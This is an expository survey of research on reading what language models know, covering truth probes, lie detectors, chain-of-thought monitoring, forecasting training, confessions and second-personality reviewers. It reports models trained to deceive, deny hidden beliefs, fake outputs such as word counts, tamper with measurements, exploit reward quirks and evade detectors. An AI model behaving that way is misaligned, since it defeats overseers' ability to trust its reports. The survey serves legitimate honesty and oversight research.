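Answering some questions means producing a plan. To find which vault design would keep the diamond safest, for example, a predictor has to search through many designs, much as an agent would. The best design for protecting the diamond could also kill anybody who comes near it. A predictor with no aims of its own could still give that answer, because the question didn't exclude designs that kill people.

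The design of Scientist AI offers a partial answer. The predictor only gives probabilities for statements that are true or false, so something else has to propose the designs. The guardrail can then treat publishing a design as an action and estimate the harm. But if the code tries a million designs and keeps the one with the best forecast, it will tend to pick one whose forecast is too favorable. For a language model, safety depends heavily on whose plan it predicts. If it predicts what a careful engineer would write, the plan may be about as safe as the engineer's own plans, but people would still have to know that the model was predicting that engineer's plan and not someone else's.

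## Can predictions be read from a model's internal activity instead of its answers?

The SmartVault's predictor has to work out what happens to the diamond before it can forecast the camera image. If developers could find that conclusion in its internal activations, they wouldn't have to rely on its answers. Researchers have looked for such conclusions with small classifiers, and with language models that describe another model's activations in words. They also read the reasoning that many models now write before answering.

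### How a probe works

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property, such as truth, from a model's activations. Developers usually make one as follows:

1. Collect statements that they know to be true or false.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Find weights that separate the true statements from the false ones.
4. Apply the same weights to statements that nobody can check.

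Most probes are linear. They calculate

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer had only two activations, and training found the weights 2 and −1 and the constant −3. A statement with activations 3 and 1 gets 6 − 1 − 3 = 2, so p is about 88 per cent. A statement with activations 1 and 2 gets −3, so p is about 5 per cent. A real layer has thousands of activations.

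A linear probe can become a human simulator if the predictor already represents what people will believe, even though the probe itself is far too simple to simulate a person watching the footage. Suppose one activation tracks whether the diamond is there, and another tracks whether people will think it is. Nobody is fooled in the training episodes, so the two activations always agree, and a probe that relies only on the one tracking belief gets every training example right. Language models learn from text in which people state their beliefs, so they may well represent those beliefs too.

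### Contrast-consistent search

An early idea was to find truth without human labels. It is now mainly of historical interest, but its failure led to later work. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Its method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".

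The activations for the two texts differ because one text ends in "Yes", and also because one is true. To remove the first difference, the method subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each of them, and does the same for "No". It then looks for a probe that minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two texts. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 50 per cent to everything:

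| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups is the true one, so Burns and colleagues counted whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to lead the models into giving more wrong answers. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of the probe on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. People had hoped for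 this result, but the evidence for it comes largely from one model, because the prompt didn't mislead most of the others.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, even one unrelated to truth. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the question contains the letter z, and the reverse when it doesn't. Its two outputs always add up to 1 and are always confident, so its loss is zero.

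The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They wrote prompts asking whether a film review was positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. On the language model Chinchilla, the label-free probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

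In a second experiment, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from an expert called Alice. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a third experiment, the prompts only described Alice's general outlook, and almost half of the CCS probes learned to predict her view of texts about companies.

Real data often contain people's opinions, though they rarely end in "Banana". A probe that tracks Alice's opinion is a small human simulator, and her opinion is as consistent under negation as the truth is. Farquhar and colleagues expected that later label-free methods would also struggle to separate a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a character it simulates. Levinstein and Herrmann were similarly sceptical in their 2023 paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*.

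### Models that make mistakes on cue

To find out whether a probe reads what a model knows, researchers need a model that knows one thing and says another. They can't usually tell when this happens by itself, so they train models to do it. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave them 96 "quirky" models. Each one answers correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and makes a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob". In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high:

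| Statement | For Alice | For Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 32 + 45 = 77 | True | False |
| 32 + 45 = 87 | False | True |
| 32 + 45 = 78 | False | False |

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. They measured how often a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A probe that followed Bob's answers would do so 53 per cent of the time, and a probe with full access to the model's knowledge would do so 87 per cent of the time. The best method reached 79 per cent, closing about three quarters of the gap between the two. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method closed 89 per cent of the gap.

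So these models still represented the right answer while giving the wrong one. The choice of layer mattered a lot, because early layers contained little information and probes on late layers sometimes gave Bob's answers. Labels also helped. CCS, which doesn't use them, closed only 54 per cent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, and 15 per cent when trained, as its inventors intended, on all the questions.

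Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple version of the anomaly detection that Christiano proposed in 2022. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged new questions that produced an unusual pattern. The best version ranked a random question of Bob's as more unusual than one of Alice's about 95 per cent of the time. It was less reliable on three sets of questions where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests that it wasn't only detecting the name, though that alone could also have produced a high score.

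One reason for caution is that every quirky model also had to answer Alice correctly, so working out the truth helped it during training. Doing so might not help a model trained only on what people believe.

### A vault written in code

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. Each program puts a diamond in a vault, and then a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. The program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector rewrites the code for the shine and description measurements, and the robber then swaps the diamond for a rock that is just as hard, so all three measurements look fine even though the diamond is gone.

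A language model learns to predict the measurements, just as the SmartVault's predictor learns to predict the footage. The developers know the truth only for simple programs without tampering. For the rest, they have to use the model's activations to tell programs that keep the diamond from those that fake all three measurements.

One technique uses failed attempts at tampering. If the shine measurement looks right but the hardness measurement looks wrong, somebody has probably interfered. A probe trained on the model's internal activity to recognise such cases may also recognise interference that makes all three measurements look right. This assumes that some attempts fail visibly, which a very capable agent might avoid.

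On the vault programs, four techniques clearly beat the simplest approaches. Results were weaker on more realistic data. In one dataset of stories, an AI must reach a profit target but may fake the bank's website instead. The clumsy-tampering probe did best on these stories but was far from perfect, and a probe trained only on the simple, trusted stories tended to rank the fakes above the real successes. On a third dataset, about whether code that passes its tests is correct, no technique did nearly as well as a model trained on the true answers.

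### Models trained to hide a fact

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they have it. One kind gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Another follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but won't reveal it. The third has learned that the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man) and gives advice to match, but when asked, it claims not to know the user's gender.

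A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret. Some techniques gave the auditor information from inside the model, while others involved only controlling the text the model received and examining what it wrote next. The best of these text-only techniques worked more than 90 per cent of the time for the hidden instruction and the user's gender. Techniques based on the model's activations also helped in most cases, but less.

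Reading the model's activations helped more when it was giving hints or advice, because it needed the secret for those tasks. A model can refuse to answer without thinking about its secret, and then there is no trace of the secret in its activations to find. For ELK, this means developers who want an agent's forecast should look at its activations while it is choosing what to do, as well as while it is answering questions about the choice.

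In an earlier draft of the paper, Cywiński and colleagues reported much better results for reading the secret word from activations. They had trained those models on little besides the secret, which left traces throughout the activations. The advantage largely disappeared when they mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data.

### Explaining activations in words

A probe answers one question, chosen in advance. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them. Part of its training was to predict the words before or after the text that produced the activations. When the other model was playing a guessing game with a secret word, the oracle could identify both the game and the word.

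An Activation Oracle is a reporter in ELK's sense, so it too could learn to give answers that sound plausible to people. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text, as any reader of it could.

*Natural language autoencoders* are trained without such questions. One model describes an activation in English, and a second tries to rebuild it from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more training rewards the first model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that versions for three Claude models recovered about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations, but stresses that this measures how well the rebuilt activations match the originals, not whether the descriptions are true.

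This closely resembles the ELK prize proposal to reward reporters whose answers help another AI, and ARC's counterexample also applies. The first model could encode its description of the activation in false sentences.

The evidence is mixed so far. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between a model with a secret word and the original model, and recovered the word in most cases. However, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues showing that explainers can pass existing tests by reading the conversation alone, and that their reports often reflect information in the explainer rather than in the model being explained.

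*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a harder test. It uses English essays by native speakers of nine languages and starts by prompting the model for the writer's native language in 32 ways. If the model can't or won't name the language even when given the essay, an explainer that only reconstructs the essay shouldn't help much to identify the language.

### Checking MechELK's figures

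*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to find the internal features that produce an answer. The method first looks for features that differ between correct and incorrect answers. It then increases each one slightly to see whether the correct answer becomes more likely. Finally, it adds the features that helped to the model's activations so that the model gives the correct answer. The second step tests one of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for a belief, that it helps determine what the model does.

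The paper's headline figures don't match its own tables:

| | Stated | Calculated from the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 84.7% | 83.4% |
| Advantage over CCS | 6.2 points | 9.4 points |
| Reduction in false positives compared with an ordinary probe | 34% | 55% |

The three errors are a reason not to rely on the numbers, but they don't look like exaggeration, because two of them make the method look worse than its tables do.

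A more serious problem is that the published formulas use the correct answer. The method selects the layer and features by how much they raise the probability of that answer, and it is then judged successful if the model gives that answer. Success may show only that people can push a model towards an answer they already have. They couldn't use the method to find out whether the diamond is in the vault, because they would need to know that already to apply the formulas.

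### Detecting lies

Much recent work tests only whether a model believes what it has just said. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. Two were probes, one used the probabilities the tested model gave to its possible replies, and one was a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning.

The detectors worked fairly well when models were prompted or pressured to lie about facts they knew, and across 31 models they tended to work better on more capable ones. Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models to hide something and deny it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the three detectors that didn't use the models' reasoning dropped from between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50, 0.52 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie.

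A score of 0.65 could mean that a detector catches 65 per cent of lies and clears 65 per cent of honest answers. If one answer in 100 is a lie, such a detector would flag 65 lies and 3,465 honest answers out of 10,000.

Cooney and colleagues also rechecked an influential earlier probe. Its developers had reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues corrected how the developers had set the threshold and found that the probe caught 73 per cent of lies.

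The problem with Alice's opinion has also appeared in a new form. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight existing probes on them. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when they had to separate right answers from wrong ones by the same character.

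*Telling FIBS* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about probes, and its tests include some in which nobody could spot the falsehood from the conversation. In one of these, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question ten times and keep the question only if the answer never changes. They then add a hint that makes the model switch to another answer, and check whether the probe detects this. The repeated questioning resembles how Ren and colleagues established a model's belief for their honesty benchmark.

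A method that works well on current models may stop working if developers start to rely on it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that a model can be trained to evade the paper's method of reading hidden knowledge, and recommends combining the method with other checks.

### Reading the written reasoning

Many models now write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. This is a convenient place to look for predictions, because an agent comparing plans may write down what it expects each one to do, in ordinary language and without being asked.

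Reading a model's reasoning can reveal a belief that the model hides in its answers. One model trained by Cooney and colleagues believed that its user was a woman. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it noted in its reasoning that the user was female and chose the feminine forms. When the user asked directly, it reasoned that it knew the answer but should deny it, and then did. The detector that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie, much better than the other detectors.

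Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is partly unfair. They used the written reasoning to confirm that their models held the hidden beliefs, so the test excluded models whose reasoning didn't reveal those beliefs.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that models at the time mostly put their deceptive plans into words and struggled to carry out complicated ones without doing so. They might need the words to plan, or the words might be a by-product. If models learn to plan without writing, their written reasoning will no longer contain the forecasts that matter. It is already incomplete, since Cywiński and colleagues mention models that used leaked test cases to solve programming problems without disclosing it. Developers could also make the reasoning less useful as evidence if they penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions deception,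 because this may train the model to deceive people without mentioning it.

### From planted secrets to forecasts

Almost all of these experiments test for knowledge that researchers put into the model. A model fine-tuned to deny that its user is a woman might still believe she is, might have come to believe the denial, or might have learned the denial as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of such models from earlier work and found little evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Both the successes and the failures are therefore weaker evidence about whether detectors work, because the models may not have held the beliefs being tested for.

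Better tests are hard to build because researchers can only confirm that a model secretly believes something if some method already detects the belief. ELK is about the beliefs that nobody can detect. Cywiński and colleagues add that a secret acquired over long and varied training may be spread more widely through a model than one planted by a single round of fine-tuning.

Most of the tests also concern settled facts, such as sums or the user's gender, whereas we want to know what an agent expects its plan to do. The vault programs come closest, because the model has to work out what the code will do to the diamond. But Roger and colleagues could check the outcome by running each program, and nobody can check a plan that might kill people by carrying it out. An agent may also never have predicted a consequence that makes no difference to its choice. An agent that cares only about the diamond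 has little reason to work out whether the security system will injure a visitor.

When an agent does have a forecast, people need its probability. The studies of quirky models and of measurement tampering tested only whether probes rank true cases above false ones, and Roger and colleagues say that none of their probes was calibrated. A probe could rank every dangerous plan above every safe one without showing whether the most dangerous plan has a 1 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of killing someone.

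## Does honesty learned where answers can be checked carry over to where they cannot?

An alternative to looking inside a model is to train it to answer honestly on questions developers can check, and hope that it stays honest on the rest. This carry-over is called *easy-to-hard generalisation*. Forecasting is a useful place to start because people can't check a forecast when they receive it but often can a few months later.

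### Training on questions that have resolved

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) use later events as free training labels. They show a language model only information from before a certain date and ask for the probability of an event after it. A proper scoring rule then rewards the model according to what happened. This training improved Qwen3-32B's *Brier score*, its average loss under the quadratic rule, by 27 per cent and halved its calibration error. The trained model also beat a related model with about seven times as many parameters.

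Newer systems also learn to look for evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment built from more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model searches the web, reads pages and looks up financial data, while filters hide anything published after the question's cutoff date. After training, a small model scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, where lower is better, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 per cent of the cost. A gap of 0.002 on 265 questions could easily be chance.

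In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to forecast the same event at several dates, so that one outcome teaches it how to weigh different amounts of evidence. They also examine GRPO, a common training algorithm that samples a group of answers to one question, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. They show that this division can distort forecasts for questions with several possible outcomes, even when the scores come from a proper scoring rule.

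Two forecasts of a yes-or-no event are enough to see how such a distortion can arise. Suppose the event has an 80 per cent chance:

| Report | Loss if it happens | Loss if it doesn't | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

The honest report has a lower average loss than the exaggerated one because it does slightly worse four times out of five but much better the fifth time. In a group of two, however, dividing by the standard deviation makes every difference the same size, so the better report always gets +1 and the worse one −1. The exaggerated report then averages 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6 and the honest one −0.6, so training makes the model overconfident.

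### Leaked answers and short horizons

When a system trains on past events, the answers already exist. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which makes training questions from daily news, cites earlier work on how online searches can leak outcomes into tests on past events. For example, a page about an election campaign may link to a later article about the winner.

Even a few leaked answers can make a forecaster look more skilled than it is. If its average loss is 0.20 and it finds the answer to one question in ten, its loss falls to 0.18. Leaks during training are worse, because they reward the model for finding answers instead of estimating probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026* therefore doesn't accept tests on past questions as conclusive evidence that a bot matches the best human forecasters.

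*FutureWorld* (2026) trains models on questions about events that haven't happened yet. It stores each forecast, waits for the outcome and then calculates the reward. Three open models improved over successive days of training. However, models can learn this way only from events that resolve soon. Waiting ten years for each reward is impractical, and a correct prediction of human extinction could never be rewarded.

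### AI and human forecasters in 2026

*AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly comparisons between professional forecasters and bots from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The professionals beat the bots in all four, though the gap in one quarter could have been chance. According to the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026), humans were still ahead in February 2026. It projected that AI could overtake its general community by April and its professionals by mid-2027.

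*Superforecasters* are people with exceptionally good forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI models had probably caught up with them on the institute's own benchmark. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench combines questions from prediction markets with questions generated automatically from databases.

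On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours, using a couple of thousand dollars' worth of data and computing power.

These results have limits. The cup's entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions look only four months ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches, even though its author works with an AI forecasting company. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024, and adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the resolved questions are mostly those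 with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but both points are fair. Short horizons matter because a forecaster who assumes that nothing will change may do well over a week but badly over five years.

An agent's forecasts about its own plans are also conditional on what it does. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

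### What a good forecasting record shows about honesty

Training on outcomes penalises a human simulator whenever people are wrong, but on many forecasting questions what people believe is hard to beat. ForecastBench's market questions include the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than that price and none reliably beat it. A system that repeated the price would have done about as well as the best of them, so a high score on these questions doesn't show that a system reports its own view.

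People also have to judge how each question resolved, so a perfect fake in the vault would still lead them to reward the human simulator.

Forecasting scores also mix honesty with accuracy. A model's score may improve because it finds better evidence or because it reports more faithfully what the evidence supports. Ye and colleagues separate the two in their theory, but a leaderboard shows only the combined score. MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, separates honesty from accuracy by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally.

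The same approach would work for forecasts. Suppose a model gives a drug a 30 per cent chance of failing its trial, but 5 per cent when it writes to investors for the manufacturer. Whatever the trial's result, it has misreported its forecast to the investors. If it gives 30 per cent both times and the true chance is 60 per cent, its forecast is wrong but consistent. The approach wouldn't catch a human simulator, which would give the same popular estimate both times.

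Researchers can tell a direct translator from a human simulator only in cases where the model knows something that the people labelling its answers would get wrong. The researchers also need to know the truth themselves, so they use questions they can check as stand-ins for questions that nobody can check.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, which Collin Burns and colleagues tested in 2023, a weak model stands in for human supervisors. It labels the training questions, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The main result, as *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes it, is that the strong models corrected some of their teachers' mistakes without seeing the right answers. They did so more reliably if they had first trained on related material without labels. One explanation is that the strong models already had the right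 concept, and using it was simpler than learning exactly when the teacher goes wrong.

However, the strong models copied other mistakes. Predictable mistakes are the dangerous ones, as with the jammed wind gauge, and people who watch a vault through a camera make predictable mistakes. Human mistakes may also be easier for a language model to copy than a small model's, because it was trained on far more text about what people believe than about what small models get wrong.

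These experiments give direct evidence about the choice between the two reporters, because they include cases where the teacher is wrong. The results are mixed, and the teachers were not people.

### Labels that predict one another

*Unsupervised elicitation* does without a teacher's labels. Contrast-consistent search, the label-free probe from the previous section, was an early example. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead have a model label a whole set of statements so that the labels fit together. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation*, gives a set of labels the score

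U = α × P − I.

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, by summing the logarithms of the probabilities it gives those labels. I counts contradictions, and α sets how much P matters. If someone marks sums as true exactly when they are correct, the model can work out the rule and predict the remaining labels, which it can't do if the marks are random. Marking everything "true" would also be predictable, but it would create contradictions, since two different answers to the same sum can't both be right.

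Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few statements, for example eight.
2. Pick a statement and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions this causes.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.
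5. Repeat from step 2, then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

Wen and colleagues compared the resulting models with ones trained on other labels. The table gives their accuracy in per cent:

| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Model's own labels | People's labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem right? | 67.0 | 77.0 | – | 78.1 |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 63.0 | 90.9 | – | 92.0 |
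| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 | – |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | – | 79.7 | – | 80.5 |

These results were so close to those from training on correct labels that Wen and colleagues suspected a mistake. They reran the experiment on a copy of the data with the labels removed, and one of the team replicated it with separate code and a different model. They also used this method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

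The blog posts matter most for ELK because people guessed the writer's gender correctly only 60 per cent of the time, so a model that copied their guesses would have scored far below 80 per cent. But the model didn't have to choose between the writer's gender and another equally prominent property. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. It finds whichever concept is most prominent to the model, and mentioning the sun is not a prominent meaning of "better poem".

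In the SmartVault, "what the guard would believe" could stand out at least as much as "what happened to the diamond". Labels based on the guard's beliefs would also predict one another and contain no contradictions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods of this general kind succeed if the probabilities the pre-trained model already assigns are a good approximation to the process that produced the data. The proof doesn't settle whether a pre-trained model assigns higher probability to true labels or to labels based on the guard's beliefs.

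### Stress tests

In the experiment with quirky models, probes trained on Alice's easy questions recovered much of the models' knowledge on Bob's hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual datasets make both easy-to-hard and unsupervised methods look too good. They made the data harder in three ways.

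**Methods for identifying true statements can pick up a more prominent property instead.** Researchers gave language models one right and one wrong solution to each maths problem and had a character agree with one of them at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. On a set of public statements, including some by politicians, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked whether they were true. The probes that learned Alice's opinion failed in the same way, but political leaning is a property that real data often contain.

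**Nearly all the examples are of one kind.** The methods had to recognise malicious computer commands after training on sets of commands in which 99 or 100 per cent were safe. No unsupervised method scored above 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained only on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, but 0.67 on one with 8 billion. The result on the larger model is impressive easy-to-hard generalisation, but the lower score on the smaller model is a reason not to rely on it.

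**Some questions have no definite answer.** Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about what the government should do. A good method would show high confidence on the maths and uncertainty on the opinions. All the methods they tested showed about the same confidence on both.

Combining the two approaches, or combining many probes, helped in some cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues used fairly small models and didn't test methods that fine-tune a model, so their results don't directly refute Wen and colleagues. But the results do show how a method could fail without anyone noticing, because on questions nobody can check, developers would see consistent, confident answers whether those answers tracked the truth or people's politics.

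### Rewarding confessions

Another approach is to ask a model to report on its own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces a second output, the *confession*, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer.

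In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model can't reliably count words, so it writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence to make it look as if it had counted. In its confession, it admits that the counts are wrong.

Four OpenAI researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare rewarding a model for reporting its own cheating to an anonymous tip line. The model can receive that reward and still keep what it gained by cheating.

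Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so if the model had misbehaved in half of them, it would have failed to confess to 8.8 per cent of its misbehaviour. OpenAI attributes most of the misses to confusion, for example when the model didn't realise that it had made a mistake, and in those cases the model would have been wrong about its behaviour but not dishonest.

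This figure mostly shows that the model is honest about things evaluators can check, since they could only calculate it by knowing what the model had done. A second experiment is more relevant to ELK. OpenAI trained a model using a weak, easily fooled judge for both its main answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge with its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its violations. So a model can become more honest even when trained with a judge that makes mistakes.

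OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence takes less effort than inventing a story that convinces the judge. Christiano and colleagues had considered a similar argument for penalising inconsistent answers, but doubted that it would hold for a much more capable system. A model that is confessing also usually has its own answer in its context, and describing that answer truthfully may be much easier than describing what a complicated plan will do to a diamond.

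Training doesn't penalize the model for confessing, but people will act on what it admits. An agent with an aim of its own might confess to miscounting words but not to having that aim, because its developers would remove the aim if they knew about it.

### Asking for the ideal evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes the evaluator in every prompt and asks the model to answer as if for an ideal one.

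In one of two small experiments, a user offered an answer to a one-digit addition problem and the model said whether it was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model earned a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s was the evaluator's suggestibility. In training, s varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt gave it as a percentage from 33 to 100. In the test, the prompt gave it as 0 per cent.

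Models trained without these descriptions agreed with 47.9 per cent of the wrong answers, and those trained with them agreed with 21.6 per cent. The second figure is an average over nine training runs. Six produced models that learned to take the description into account, and three produced models that kept flattering the user.

The model had to generalize less far than the description "0 per cent" suggests. At any stated percentage below 67 (s below 1), honesty already earned more than flattery in training, so the model only had to continue a pattern that training had rewarded. In the SmartVault, by contrast, no evaluator in training would ever reward the truth about a perfect fake.

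The other experiment had no ideal evaluator in training. The models learned from political texts written from four slanted perspectives, two progressive and two conservative, and then had to write for an unbiased evaluator. They were even-handed in 64.8 per cent of cases with the descriptions and 49.8 per cent without them. The original model was even-handed in 82.0 per cent of cases before this training, so the descriptions prevented a little under half of the loss. This is better evidence that a model can generalise beyond the evaluators in its training, but the model already knew how to write even-handedly, so the experiment does not test whether it would reveal a hidden fact.

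### An honest second personality

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) give a model a second personality that reviews the first one's work. This personality is a small set of extra weights. Developers leave these off while the model answers, so they can't affect the answer, then switch them on and ask for an honest review.

Dietz and colleagues recognised that a reviewer could learn to say what an outsider would conclude from the answer. To make this harder, they gave the model each task twice, once with neutral instructions and once with instructions that encouraged bad behaviour, such as flattering the author of an essay. Another AI system, with access to the instructions behind each answer, wrote the reviews for training. This resembles the ELK proposal to have a trusted person tamper with the vault and then label the episode.

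They tested the method on a model that researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a reward system and never to admit it. One quirk was a preference for answers that mention the population of a country. The reviews used for training never mentioned these quirks. The best version did as follows:

| Reviewer | Quirky answers caught | Normal answers cleared | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model without its second personality | 0% | 100% | 50% |
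| An ordinary model that sees only the text | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The second personality | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

On the same measure, the average improved from 50 to 96 per cent. The paper's abstract compares the 96 per cent with a baseline near zero, but that baseline counts only the quirky answers. A version that had learned nothing about reward hacking or flattery also reached 96 per cent, so it had carried honesty over from other topics.

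Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to distinguishing a translator from a simulator. The second personality often named the invented quirks, and even referred to a made-up Oxford study that was part of them. An outsider could notice that an answer looked odd, but couldn't know about the quirks. However, the model already held this knowledge in human terms, so the second personality didn't have to translate anything. As with the planted secrets in the previous section, it is unclear whether the method would work on knowledge the model had acquired by itself.

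Dietz and colleagues also tried to measure how much a reviewer relies on outward clues by swapping the instructions that came with the answers. Accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points for a model trained on its own answers, and by 4.5 points for one trained on a different model's answers, which therefore had no access to the reasoning behind them. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to the first model's knowledge of its own reasoning, though they call the estimate approximate. By this measure, the reviewers relied about equally on outward clues and on such knowledge.

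Without specific training, the second personality failed at one task, detecting made-up statistics. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a number without internally representing it as false. The same could happen with an agent's forecasts. If an agent writes that a plan has a 3 per cent chance of injuring someone because such reports usually contain numbers like that, it may have no other estimate for an honest personality to reveal.

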